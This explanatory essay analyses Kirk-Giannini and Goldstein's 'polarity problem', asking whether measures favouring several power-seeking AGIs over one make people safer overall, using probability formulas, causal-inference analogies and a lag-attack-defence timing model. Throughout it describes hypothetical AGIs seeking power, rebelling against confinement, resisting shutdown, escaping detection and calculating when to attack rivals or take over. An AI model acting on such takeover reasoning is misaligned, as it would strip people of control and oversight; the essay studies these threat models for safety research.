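# Whether measures that favour several AGIs over one also make humanity safer overall

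## The question and the eight measures behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Many companies are trying to build it, and some researchers fear that such a system would seek power and take it from people. If that happens, it may matter a great deal whether one AGI ends up in control or several AGIs hold each other in check. Some philosophers think people would be safer with several, and have proposed measures to make that outcome more likely. It is harder to say whether those measures would also make people safer overall.

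One measure is to add more competitors. For example, if one company is two years ahead of the field, a government might pay for three new projects to catch up. If the leader's AGI turns out to seek power, it will then have less time to disable its rivals before they can defend themselves, so it is less likely to gain sole control. But there will also be three more groups to persuade not to build a power-seeking AGI and to monitor for dangerous systems, which makes such an AGI more likely to exist. Whether people are safer overall depends on which effect is larger.

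### Terms

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein (2023), in *The Polarity Problem*, use "AGI" to mean only an artificial general intelligence that is strategic and seeks power. Following the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, they say a system plans as an agent if it makes and carries out plans using models of the world, and has strategic awareness if those models are good enough to show what it would gain from power over people. A power-seeking AGI meets both conditions and also tries to gain and keep power. They also assume that any such AGI can improve its own abilities and will do so when it gets the chance, so they expect every AGI that survives to become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person.

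An AGI is aligned if its goals are compatible with human survival and interests. On these definitions, a power-seeking AGI can also be aligned, since it might use its power for people's benefit. So some of the worlds that contain a power-seeking AGI are good.

In a unipolar outcome, one AGI ends up in control and no rival can check it. In a multipolar outcome, two or more AGIs survive and none can disable all the others. The terms come from international relations, where scholars often call a world with two great powers bipolar, but here two AGIs count as multipolar.

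A project is a company, state or group that is trying to build AGI. The number of projects can differ from the number of AGIs. Ten projects could end in a unipolar outcome if the first AGI disables the rest, and one project could release several AGIs. Some writers use "unipolar" to describe the number of projects instead. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, for example, counts a future in which a government nationalises the AI laboratories as unipolar. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would count it as unipolar only if a single AGI, and not the government, ended up in charge.

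Two older terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of this debate. A "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead large enough to let whoever has it take over the world. A "singleton" is a world with a single decision-maker at the top, such as an AGI or a world government. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, uses both terms for the case of one dominant AGI. He thinks a multipolar outcome is more likely, partly because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns and competitors are close together. If so, measures that favour several AGIs have less to achieve, but their side effects are just as large.

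### Where the question comes from

Kirk-Giannini, of Rutgers University–Newark, and Goldstein, then at Australian Catholic University, wrote the paper for a fellowship that brought philosophers into AI safety research. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* dates the draft to 23 May 2023. It appeared online in *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, a series of work in progress meant to collect comments. It seems to have stayed a draft, since the Center's profile page *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* lists it with no journal, next to another paper by the same two authors that was published in the journal *AI & Society*.

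Most of the paper is about the probability of a unipolar outcome, given that at least one power-seeking AGI exists. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call determining this probability the polarity problem. They build a series of models of a contest between AGIs and draw from them eight measures that would make a multipolar outcome more likely. They tentatively favour that outcome because several AGIs would give people more than one chance of finding a powerful ally.

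In the conclusion they warn that a measure they recommend may raise the chance of a safe outcome if a power-seeking AGI exists, yet not raise it overall. The first is the measure's conditional effect. Its overall effect also includes the worlds where nobody builds such an AGI and the worlds where somebody catches it in time. The distinction is easy to overlook because every model in the paper starts with an AGI that already exists, so none of them can show whether a measure affects the chance of that AGI appearing.

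### Two ways of never facing the problem

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein name two ways people might never need to care how many AGIs there are. People could decide never to build power-seeking AGIs, or they could detect and disable them before they can take power from anyone.

Whether a country or company would decide not to build depends first on how much money and military strength it would give up. It also depends on whether instrumental convergence holds. This is the idea that AGIs with very different goals might all come to seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review this argument under the name "the Problem of Power-Seeking" and present it as holding only under certain assumptions. If most AGIs would seek power whatever their designers wanted, then a promise to build no power-seeking AGI is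 close to a promise to build no AGI, and few projects would sign it. If designers can avoid the trait, the promise requires giving up much less, and a rule against power-seeking AGIs could leave most of the industry's plans unchanged.

Detecting and disabling an AGI has to work before the AGI is "released", the paper's term for when it starts pursuing its goals on its own. Release can happen by design, by accident, or through the AGI's own efforts. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein thought it an open question whether people could catch an AGI before then, and they linked the answer to two unsolved research problems. The first is scalable oversight, which is supervision that still works when the system is more capable than its supervisors. The second is the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable AGI that will let people switch it off.

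Philosophers still disagree about how strongly the shutdown problem supports expecting a catastrophe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) asks whether the usual informal and formal presentations of the problem strengthen that case. It also reports that some technical strategies for solving the problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning that the safeguard reduces performance. This matters for any measure that adds competitors, because a developer with rivals close behind has more reason to leave out such a safeguard.

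### The eight measures

In the paper, the contest between AGIs depends mostly on timing. The first AGI wins sole control if it can disable the second before the second has a defence ready. This depends on three quantities: attack time (how long an AGI takes to plan and carry out a disabling attack), defence time (how long a defence takes) and lag time (how far the second AGI's development trails the first's). Four of the measures change these times, and the other four change what an AGI believes or wants so that it decides against attacking.

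| Measure | What it would involve | The authors' verdict on overall safety |
|---|---|---|
| Defence head start | Developers find and patch weaknesses in their own AGI before it has to defend itself | Helpful in its own right |
| More projects | More companies, states or groups try to build AGI, so the second AGI follows sooner after the first | Doubtful |
| Limited resources | AGIs get less computing power and other resources, so attacks take longer to prepare | Helpful in its own right |
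| Less information about rivals | Each AGI knows less about what the others can do, so it is less sure that an attack would work | Probably harmless |
| Weaker incentives to dominate | Designers build AGIs that gain little from sole control, for instance because they care mostly about the near future | Helpful in its own right |
| Costly failure | An AGI that attacks and fails loses trade or faces retaliation | Probably harmless |
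| Uncertainty about position | No AGI can be sure whether it is ahead of the others or behind | Probably harmless |
| More varied AGIs | AGIs differ in design and so in their weak points, which makes it harder to disable all of them | Doubtful |

The labels in the last column summarise a few sentences in the paper's conclusion. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein attach no numbers to them. "Probably harmless" means they expect the measure to favour a multipolar outcome without making people less safe in some other way.

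They are most clearly doubtful about increasing the number of projects. More projects make it less likely that everyone will agree not to build AGI, and make detecting and disabling projects harder, so the measure weakens both ways of avoiding the problem. They conclude only that it "may not have an all-things-considered positive effect". Yet this measure also has the most advantages once AGIs exist. It shortens the lag between the first AGI and the second. An attacker must also split its resources among more targets and beat them all to gain sole control, and if it fails, more parties can punish it.

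A similar warning applies to making AGIs more varied, but for a different reason. A technique that aligns one AGI may not work on another that is built differently. Having fewer aligned AGIs would make people less safe even in worlds where several AGIs survive, so this problem reduces the measure's conditional benefit as well as safety in the worlds the models leave out. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not separate these two effects, and their conclusion about variety is vaguer than their conclusion about the number of AGIs.

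The three "probably harmless" verdicts, including the one on costly failure, rest on very little argument. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that an AGI will hold back from attacking if it has valuable trade to lose, and that trade is more likely when AGIs differ from one another. They also suggest that sanctions for a failed attack would be heavier with more AGIs to impose them. But variety and numbers are the two measures they doubt. Another deterrent they suggest is the prospect of a long and damaging war, but they say elsewhere that such a war could kill human bystanders. So it matters a lot how someone makes failure costly. A trade arrangement among existing AGIs looks harmless enough, but launching new projects to supply the sanctions would have all the problems of the measure above.

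Giving AGIs less information about their rivals might cause the attacks it is meant to prevent, if AGIs can make binding agreements. Political scientists commonly hold that rivals who know each other's strength can avoid war by agreeing on a settlement that reflects it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that this works only if the parties can strike bargains and keep them, and they assume AGIs cannot. Goldstein's later paper, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), takes up the bargaining approach and argues that poor information about AI capabilities makes war between AI systems and humans more likely. It does not refute the earlier verdict, because it concerns war with humans rather than war between AGIs, but it shows how much that verdict depends on the assumption about bargaining.

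They describe no method for creating uncertainty about position. The obvious one is secrecy between projects. People could in principle keep facts from the AGIs while sharing them with each other, but an AGI with internet access can read whatever the projects publish. Projects that publish nothing are harder for outsiders to inspect, so this secrecy would weaken detection, which is one of the two ways out.

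The remaining measures have benefits that do not depend on the number of AGIs. Limited resources would slow AGI research and give people longer to coordinate. Weaker incentives to dominate could mean that fewer AGIs seek power, since an AGI that can gain only so much has little reason to control the world. This assumes that designers can limit an AGI's goals in this way. If they could do so reliably, they would already have solved part of the alignment problem, though limiting an AGI's goals may be easier than giving it the right ones.

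On a defence head start, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that tools for finding and patching weaknesses automatically would also make it harder for a misaligned AGI to take power from people. They do not consider that applying the same patches to the AGI itself might make it harder for people to disable. Patching the power grid or the banks does not carry this risk, so the case for a defence head start is stronger when everyone gets the tools than when the tools only harden the AGIs.

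Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a defence head start, more projects and limited resources to be relatively expensive and to have an uncertain effect on the outcome. They think working on AGIs' beliefs and values may be more feasible. Two of the three measures they consider helpful in their own right are therefore among the expensive ones.

They also advise readers to reverse every recommendation if they think a single AGI would be safer. This is reasonable for a measure such as uncertainty about position, whose only known benefit is a multipolar outcome. It is poor advice for the limited resources measure, because slower research would give people more time to work towards whichever outcome was safer.

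## How a measure can help in one case and harm overall

Five probabilities are enough to show how a measure can help once a power-seeking AGI exists and still leave people less safe overall. Let p be the chance that at least one such AGI gets loose, meaning that it is released and nobody catches it before it can take power. If one does, q is the chance of a multipolar outcome. The other three are the chances that people end up safe: s0 if no AGI gets loose, sm if several survive, and su if one ends up in control.

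With probability 1 − p, no AGI gets loose. With probability p × q, several AGIs survive, and with probability p × (1 − q), a single AGI takes control. These cases cover everything and cannot overlap, so multiplying each by its chance of safety and adding up gives:

overall safety = (1 − p)·s0 + p·[q·sm + (1 − q)·su]

The part in square brackets is the chance of safety given that an AGI is loose. A measure's conditional effect is the change in that part alone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built their models to study q. A measure can raise q, and therefore conditional safety, but still lower overall safety because it also raises p.

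### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that s0 is 0.95, sm is 0.5 and su is 0.3, and that a measure raises q from 0.3 to 0.5 but also raises p from 0.6 to 0.7. The effect is easiest to follow by imagining 1,000 possible worlds.

| | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds with a loose AGI | 600 | 700 |
| Safe worlds among them | 216 | 280 |
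| Worlds without a loose AGI | 400 | 300 |
| Safe worlds among them | 380 | 285 |
| Conditional safety | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Overall safety | 0.596 | 0.565 |

Conditional safety rises by four percentage points, but overall safety falls by about three. The better odds make 24 more of the original 600 worlds safe. But the measure also moves 100 worlds from a group where 95 of them would have been safe to one where only 40 are, so 55 fewer of those worlds are safe.

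With q at 0.5, the measure stops making people safer overall once p reaches about 0.644. In general, p can rise by a factor of (s0 − old conditional safety) / (s0 − new conditional safety) before the gain is lost. Here that factor is 0.59/0.55, a rise of about 7% whatever p was to begin with. Even a measure that guaranteed a multipolar outcome would leave people no safer if it raised p to about 0.79.

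The measure can also fail if p stays the same. If it lowers both sm and su by 0.04, conditional safety falls back to 0.36, which erases the gain. Smaller side effects can together erase almost all of the gain, for example if p rises to 0.62 and both sm and su fall by 0.02.

These results depend heavily on s0. If people would face serious dangers even without a loose AGI, s0 is lower and they lose less when p rises. With s0 below 0.64, the measure in the table would make people safer overall, despite the higher p. So two people who agree about all of a measure's effects on AGIs can still disagree about whether to adopt it, because one of them is more worried about other dangers, such as nuclear war.

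By the same arithmetic, a measure that makes a single AGI more likely to win could still be the safer choice. Suppose governments merged several projects into one, and this lowered q from 0.3 to 0.1 and p from 0.6 to 0.5. Conditional safety would fall to 0.32, but overall safety would rise to 0.635.

### How measures change the other terms

All eight measures aim at q, but between them they can change every term in the formula.

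The value of p depends on how likely someone is to build a power-seeking AGI and how likely people are to catch it in time. If the chance of building one is 0.8 and people would catch it one time in four, p is 0.6. A measure that raises the chance of building one to 0.84 and cuts the chance of catching it to one in six brings p to 0.7. Each change looks small, but together they are enough to produce the loss in the table.

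More projects can raise p even if nobody works faster or less carefully. Suppose there are four projects, each with the same independent chance of letting an AGI loose, and that p is 0.6. Adding a fifth raises p to about 0.68, which is past the break-even point of 0.644. Real projects are not independent, since they share methods and hire each other's staff. If they would all make the same mistake, a fifth project adds less risk. Competition may also make every project hurry, which would add more risk.

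Secrecy between projects can raise p as well, while limited resources and weaker incentives to dominate should lower it.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take su to be roughly the chance that the winning AGI is aligned. If more varied AGIs are harder to align, variety could lower su, and sm with it. Costly failure could lower sm if failure means a long war. A defence head start could even raise s0, because software that finds and patches weaknesses in hospitals and power grids also protects them from human attackers.

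We know the likely direction of most of these effects but not their size. That is a serious problem when a change of four points is enough to reverse the answer.

### Why the worlds before and after are different worlds

A measure can change which worlds have a loose AGI. So if we assess it by asking how safe people would be if an AGI got loose, with and without the measure, we may be comparing two different sets of worlds.

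The same thing can happen in a school. Suppose a school starts a programme for struggling pupils, and many who would have dropped out now stay and sit the final exam. Their below-average scores lower the school's average. Anyone who looked only at the exam results would think the programme had harmed learning, even if every pupil had learned more.

*Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) discusses this problem for school programmes, job training and medicine, and uses an invented drug trial to show how badly it can mislead. Among patients who would have survived with or without the drug, it raises the average quality-of-life score from 700 to 900. Yet survivors who took the drug average 700 and survivors who did not average 750, which makes the drug look harmful. The average for the treated group is low because the drug also kept alive a large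 group of frail patients, who score 600.

Rubin's solution is to sort patients by whether they would live with the drug and without it. Some would live either way, some only with the drug, some only without it, and some would die either way. He calls this principal stratification. The drug cannot change a patient's group, so a comparison within one group is fair.

We can sort possible worlds in the same way. Assume for simplicity that the measure in the worked example never prevents a loose AGI. Then 600 worlds have one either way, 100 have one only because of the measure and 300 never have one. With the measure, 280 of the 700 worlds with a loose AGI are safe, but those 280 could be spread in many ways:

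| Safe among the 600 with a loose AGI either way | Safe among the 100 added by the measure | Conditional safety | Overall safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.565 |
| 240 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.565 |
| 216 | 64 | 0.40 | 0.565 |

Without the measure, 216 of the 600 worlds were safe. So in the last row, the measure has not improved safety in the worlds that would have had a loose AGI anyway. Conditional safety still rises from 0.36 to 0.40 because the added worlds are less dangerous than the original ones. This could happen if the most reckless developers would let an AGI loose whatever anyone did, and the measure mostly added worlds where more careful developers let one loose.

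Statisticians call this post-treatment bias. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) explains that we should expect it when the treatment affects a later event that shares causes with the outcome. Among cases where the event happened, treatment and outcome will then usually look related even if the treatment changed nobody's outcome. Here the event is an AGI getting loose, and the shared cause is how careful developers are. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) warn in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that experimenters often distort their own results this way without noticing.

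Good data may not remove the problem either. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) works through a trial of 861 patients with severe lung failure, who received either gentler or traditional mechanical ventilation. About 75% survived with gentler ventilation and 65% with traditional. The trial data did not settle whether gentler ventilation helped people breathe unaided by day 28. Among patients who would have survived either way, the estimated effect on the share breathing unaided was a fall of anywhere from 2 to 18 percentage points, and after allowing for sampling error it could have been zero. Even this range assumes that gentler ventilation killed nobody who would otherwise have lived. Nobody can run a trial on AGI, so there is much less hope of learning how a measure affects the worlds that would have a loose AGI either way.

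We don't need to know this to work out the overall effect, because every row of the table gives the same overall safety. People in a world with no loose AGI are still either safe or not, so we can compare all the worlds with the measure to all the worlds without it. By contrast, medical researchers studying quality of life are drawn to comparing only survivors, because a patient who has died has no quality of life to measure.

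### Direct and total effects

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's models avoid post-treatment bias because they hold the existence of an AGI fixed while varying everything else. They therefore study what *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of a treatment when an intermediate event is held constant. The overall effect here is the total effect, which also includes whatever the treatment does by changing that event.

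The worked example divided the total loss of 31 safe worlds into a direct gain of 24 and an indirect loss of 55. That division is right only if the measure leaves the old and added worlds equally safe, as in the middle row of the table. In the top row, the direct gain is 54 and the indirect loss is 85. In the bottom row, there is no direct gain, and the indirect loss is 31. The textbook points out that dividing an effect like this requires an assumption that no experiment could ever check, though calculating the total does not require it.

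This matters most for forecasts. Someone might ask experts how likely people are to survive if a power-seeking AGI gets loose, first assuming three projects and then ten. A higher answer for ten would not show that more projects would help in any given world, because the experts may be imagining different developers in each case.

### AGI that only comes sooner

Some measures might lead to a loose AGI sooner without making one more likely in the end. Such a measure raises p if p is the chance of a loose AGI by a set date, such as 2035, but not if p is the chance of one ever occurring. Anyone using the formula therefore has to say what period p covers.

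With no deadline, bringing AGI forward lowers both sm and su, because people have less time to learn how to align AGIs and to prepare for them. In the worked example, a fall of 0.04 in both cancels the measure's gain. If each extra year of preparation would add one percentage point to both, a measure that brings AGI forward by four years is no better than doing nothing. If each year would add two points, bringing AGI forward by two years is enough to cancel the gain. An earlier AGI might also have benefits that count in the measure's favour, for instance if an aligned one ended some other danger sooner.

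In practice, it is hard to bring AGI forward without also changing p. Time for alignment work is usually also time to work out how to catch an AGI before it is released and to agree on rules against building one.

Timing also makes it harder to compare the same worlds with and without the measure. I assumed above that 600 worlds have a loose AGI either way. If it arrives in 2032 with the measure and in 2036 without it, people will have different defences against it. Grouping worlds by whether an AGI gets loose hides this difference, and grouping them by the exact date creates an unlimited number of groups.

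### Outcomes that are worse than others

The formula treats every outcome as safe or unsafe, but some unsafe outcomes are much worse than others. People might survive but permanently lose control of their future, they might die out, or huge numbers of them might suffer for a long time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say in a footnote that the threats they discuss include both extinction and extreme suffering, but they do not weigh one against the other.

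We can extend the formula by giving each outcome a value and replacing s0, sm and su with average values. For example, with invented numbers again:

| Outcome | Value | Chance with several AGIs | Chance with one AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are safe | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| People survive but lose control for good | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Mass suffering | −1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
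| Average value | | 0.46 | 0.37 |

Several AGIs are still better on average, but the gap has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.09. If mass suffering has a value of −3, several AGIs average 0.26 and one AGI averages 0.33. The order reverses once mass suffering is a little more than twice as bad as safety is good. Past that point, a measure that raises q makes things worse even if it doesn't change p.

I gave several AGIs a higher chance of causing mass suffering than a single AGI because they might fight each other or threaten people to gain an advantage. This may be wrong, and a single AGI with cruel goals would have nobody to stop it. But we cannot decide which outcome to prefer from the chance of safety alone.

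Rubin faced a similar problem in medicine. He objected to scoring a dead patient's quality of life as zero because this presents a value judgement as a fact. In a version of his example where all four patient groups are the same size, that score reduces the drug's measured benefit to zero. Anyone who assigns numbers to extinction and mass suffering is making the same kind of judgement and should say so.

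### If AGI is coming anyway

People who favour more projects can reply that AGI is nearly certain. If p, the probability of AGI, is close to 1, worlds without AGI hardly affect overall safety. Overall safety is then almost the same as conditional safety, so a measure that improves one should improve the other.

This is correct as arithmetic. In the worked example, if p starts above about 0.93, no rise in p can cancel the gain from raising q to 0.5, because p cannot exceed 1. Even if p goes from 0.95 to 1, overall safety still rises from about 0.39 to 0.40.

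However, p is the chance that a power-seeking AGI gets loose, which can be far from certain even if somebody is sure to build AGI in the ordinary sense. Suppose AGI is inevitable, but there is a 40% chance that every AGI either does not seek power or is caught in time. Then p is 0.6, the starting value in the worked example. To defend the reply, someone would have to argue that nearly all AGIs will seek power and that people will almost never catch them, which is much more pessimistic than claiming that AGI is coming.

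Even for someone who accepts the reply, the measure can still do harm if adding projects brings AGI forward by a few years or leads developers to skip some of their safety work. If AGI is certain to get loose, so that p is 1, raising q from 0.3 to 0.5 lifts safety from 0.36 to 0.40. A fall of 0.04 in both sm and su cancels that gain, just as it did when p was 0.6. I think the reply is a good reason to worry less about p, but anyone who makes it should worry more about sm and su, since by their own account people will almost certainly have to live with whatever AGIs the projects produce.

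## A timing model of when one AGI can disable the rest

The formula for overall safety takes as given q, the chance that several AGIs survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built their Lag-Attack-Defense model to work out what q depends on. It treats the contest between two AGIs as a race between one's attack and the other's defence.

### The race between attack and defence

In this model, the leader is the AGI that appears first and the laggard is the other one. Each goes through a takeoff, which starts when the AGI comes into existence and ends when it is pursuing its own goals and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. An attack is anything that permanently takes power from a rival that has no defence in place. Attack time and defence time both start at the end of takeoff, and lag time runs from the start of the leader's takeoff to the start of the laggard's.

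The simplest version of the model makes eight assumptions:

- The leader either attacks or pursues other goals, and the laggard either defends or pursues other goals.
- Each attacks or defends as soon as it can.
- Both know which of them is ahead.
- There are only two AGIs.
- An attack always works on a rival that has not finished its defence and never works on one that has.
- The two AGIs meet only once.
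- Each chooses without knowing what the other has chosen.
- They cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

Suppose takeoff lasts 200 days, the lag is 30 days, an attack takes 20 days and a defence takes 10. The leader finishes takeoff on day 200 and can attack on day 220. The laggard starts on day 30, finishes takeoff on day 230 and has its defence ready on day 240, which is 20 days too late. In general, the leader wins sole control if:

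takeoff time + attack time < lag time + takeoff time + defence time

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels out:

attack time < lag time + defence time

A laggard that can defend as fast as the leader can attack will still lose, because it starts later. The result would be the same whether takeoff lasted 200 days or 2,000, as long as it lasted equally long for both AGIs.

Bostrom thought the shape of takeoff matters. In his example, a project takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. It reaches a crossover point after nine months and needs only three more months to finish. A project with a six-month lead would become strongly superintelligent three months before its nearest rival reached the crossover point, and Bostrom thought this would let it take over the world. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape of takeoff changes none of the three times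 in their model. They also assume that a finished defence always holds, however much more capable the attacker is. They accept that their reply fails if victory depends on relative capability. Even if it doesn't, a leader that far ahead could probably plan its attack faster, and a shorter attack time matters in their model.

The model leaves out another effect of takeoff length. A slow takeoff gives people longer to catch an AGI before it gets loose, so it could lower p while leaving q unchanged.

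### How likely the leader is to win

Nobody knows how long an attack, a defence or the lag would last, but a rough ranking of the three sets a minimum for the leader's chance of winning. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence alone takes longer than the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein list the six possible orders of the three durations and give probabilities for someone who expects the lag to last months, attacks and defences to take days, and defences to take about half as long as attacks.

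| Order, from longest to shortest | Does the leader win? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | Yes | 0.70 |
| Lag, defence, attack | Yes | 0.20 |
| Defence, attack, lag | Yes | 0.01 |
| Defence, lag, attack | Yes | 0.01 |
| Attack, lag, defence | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |
| Attack, defence, lag | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |

The probabilities of the four certain wins add up to 0.92, so this person should put the chance of a unipolar outcome at 0.92 or more. In the last two rows, the leader still wins if the lag and the defence together take longer than the attack. For example, with a lag of 6 days and a defence of 5, the leader wins if its attack takes 10 days but not if it takes 12.

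They model each time as normally distributed to get an exact figure. The table shows the means and standard deviations for two of their examples. They don't state a unit, but days would fit.

| Lag time | Attack time | Defence time | Chance of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | About 1 |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | About 0.003 |

The chance of a unipolar outcome can change a lot when the average times change. In the bottom row, the lag and the defence together average 18 days, and the attack averages 30. If the attack averaged 25 days, the chance would rise to about 5%, and at 18 days it would be 50%.

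Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that both the lag and the defence are likely to take longer than the attack. For defence, they draw on cybersecurity research. Suppose an attacker and a defender can each afford to find one weakness in the defender's software. The defender is safe only if both happen to find the same one. With far more money, the defender could find and fix nearly all of its weaknesses, so the advantage may move to defence as both sides spend more. The lag depends partly on the number of projects and partly on whether progress comes in jumps, since a project that makes a sudden jump could stay well ahead for some time.

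### The measures that change the times

A defence head start shortens defence time, and more projects shorten the lag. Limited resources lengthen attack time and probably defence time, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that they don't change the lag. In their example, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the laggard's defence is ready after 101 days and the leader wins by one day. If both AGIs have fewer resources and need 50% longer to attack or defend, the attack takes 150 days and the defence 75. The lag is still 51 days, so the laggard is ready after 126 days and survives.

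They think defence probably takes longer than attack, but they do not check how these measures perform in that case. In the simple model, two of the three timing measures then fail to prevent a unipolar outcome. Adding projects fails, however many there are, because the leader wins even with no lag. Slowing both sides by the same proportion also fails. If an attack takes 50 days and a defence takes 60, making both twice as slow gives 100 and 120. Defence then takes 20 days longer than attack instead of 10, which leaves the laggard worse off.

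Even if attack takes longer than defence, the limits may have to be severe. Attack and defence times must both be multiplied by more than lag / (attack − defence). This factor is only 1.02 in the resource example, because the leader barely wins without the limits, but it is 20 in the example with a 60-day lag.

The lag probably wouldn't stay the same either, since slower research could also delay the laggard's arrival. If all three times in the resource example grow by 50%, they become 150, 75 and 76.5, and the leader wins again. Limits meant to favour a multipolar outcome should therefore mainly restrict what a finished AGI can use, while limits meant to give people more time to prepare should restrict research. A single policy might do both, but it would then have less effect on the number of AGIs.

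The effect of limits also depends on whom they bind: a unipolar outcome becomes more likely if they bind only the laggard, and less likely if they bind only the leader. For example, a ban on selling advanced chips to countries that are already behind would lengthen the lag, and probably the laggard's defence time too, without slowing the leader's attack.

A defence head start can turn a slow defence into a fast one. It still fails if the lag is longer than the attack, because the leader then strikes before the laggard has finished takeoff. In the example with a 60-day lag, people would need to have the laggard's defence ready more than 54 days before its takeoff ended. This may be possible, since engineers can patch a system long before it becomes an AGI.

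Sometimes two measures work only in combination. Suppose an attack takes 10 days, a defence takes 12 days and the lag is 30 days. Cutting the defence to 2 days makes the laggard ready after 32 days, and cutting the lag to 3 days makes it ready after 15, both too late to stop the attack. Doing both makes it ready after 5 days, in time to survive. Someone who tested each measure separately would wrongly conclude that neither helps.

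As a rough illustration of how more projects would shorten the lag, suppose each project is equally likely to begin its AGI's takeoff at any point in a five-year period, independently of the others. The average gap between the first two takeoffs is a year with four projects and six months with nine. Reducing it to ten days would take more than 180 projects. Going from four projects to nine also brings the earliest takeoff forward, from an average of one year into the period to six months. Real projects copy each other, so the gaps may be much shorter than this, but copying shortens them whether or not anyone adds projects.

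### When an AGI would choose to attack

In a later version of the model, the leader attacks only if it expects to do better by attacking. Let P be its own estimate of the chance that an attack would work, either because it is fast enough or because the laggard does not defend. If it maximises expected utility, the leader attacks when:

P × (gain from winning) > (1 − P) × (loss from failing)

Compared with not attacking, the gain is how much more the leading AGI values winning, and the loss is how much less it values a failed attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the gain to be much larger than the loss. If the leader doesn't attack, it still has a rival that may get in its way or one day overtake it. If it attacks and fails, it has wasted some resources and may lose trade. If a failed attack left the leader no worse off, it would attack however small its chance of success.

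The laggard almost always defends. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader will attack and, if so, an 8% chance that its own defence will be ready in time. Defending cuts its risk of losing everything from 50% to 46%. The improvement is small, but under the model's assumptions, so is the sacrifice of building a defence compared with losing everything.

Less information about rivals lowers P, weaker incentives to dominate reduce the gain, and harsher consequences for failure increase the loss. The authors give no utilities, so suppose the leader values winning at 100, not attacking at 20, and failing at 10. The gain is then 80 and the loss 10, and the leader attacks whenever P is above about 11%. The table shows how far each measure would have to go to stop a leader that puts its chances at 92%.

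| Measure | Change needed if nothing else changes |
|---|---|
| Less information about rivals | P falls from 92% to below 11% |
| Weaker incentives to dominate | Gain falls from 80 to less than 0.9 |
| Costly failure | Loss rises from 10 to more than 920 |

Smaller changes can be enough when combined. If P fell to 60%, the gain fell to 40 and the loss rose to 70, the leader would hold back.

Limiting what a leading AGI knows about its rival looks especially weak as a measure by itself. A leader that knew nothing about its rival and put its chances at 50% would still attack. The paper recommends the measure on the expectation that a well-informed AGI would be confident of winning. But if the rival had good defences, a well-informed leader would stay at peace, while an ignorant one might attack and fail. The outcome of a failed attack would still be multipolar, but people could die in the fighting.

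It may also be difficult to keep AGIs ignorant of each other's strength. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) analyses a game in which an AI can publish proof of how strong a defender is. A strong defender benefits from publishing because the attacker then leaves it alone. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness, and a strong defender that stayed silent would face a major attack that cut its payoff from 3 to 0. AGIs with good defences would have the same reason to prove their strength, so people would have to stop them from doing that as well as from spying on each other. In another of the paper's games, though, an AI's private information reduces the defender's payoff from 3 to 2, so more information is not always better for the side under threat.

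### AGIs that gain little from control

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest weakening an AGI's incentives with a bounded utility function, which limits how much the AGI can value any outcome. Making it care mostly about the near future might weaken those incentives, because sole control and sharing would look similar in the short term.

Related proposals aim to keep an AGI from rebelling against people. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Salamon and Shulman imagined a confined AGI that believes rebelling would give it an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down. It could instead cooperate in return for a reward. If the AGI valued resources without limit, the reward would have to be enormous, but if that limit were low enough, a small reward might be sufficient.

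Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) gives a precise version, in which an AI with wealth w has utility:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

The larger α is, the sooner extra money stops mattering to the AI. Suppose α is 0.01 per dollar, rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people would honour a promise to pay it. Promising it about $394 would be enough to stop it rebelling. If α were 0.000001 per dollar, it would take about $3.94 million, which people might still be able to afford if the AGI did very valuable work.

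But the offer works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover, and Forethought accepts that an extremely powerful AI might be too confident in a takeover to accept. The leader in the timing model is often that confident. If it is 92% sure that it can disable its rival, it will accept only if it sees more than a 92% chance of getting what it wants peacefully.

An AGI that wants only modest resources may still attack a rival to protect itself. Suppose the leader sees a 15% chance that the laggard will later disable it, and a 92% chance of keeping what it has if it attacks first. Doing nothing gives it only an 85% chance, so it would attack for safety even if it had no interest in ruling the world. Weakening an AGI's incentive to take over may therefore do little unless it also has a good defence and knows it.

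A commenter in the discussion *Risk averse AIs* objects that risk-averse AIs might accept deals only until a later takeover became possible. That is a serious problem for preventing takeover altogether, but it matters less for whether more than one AGI remains, since the lagging AGI could use the delay to finish its defence.

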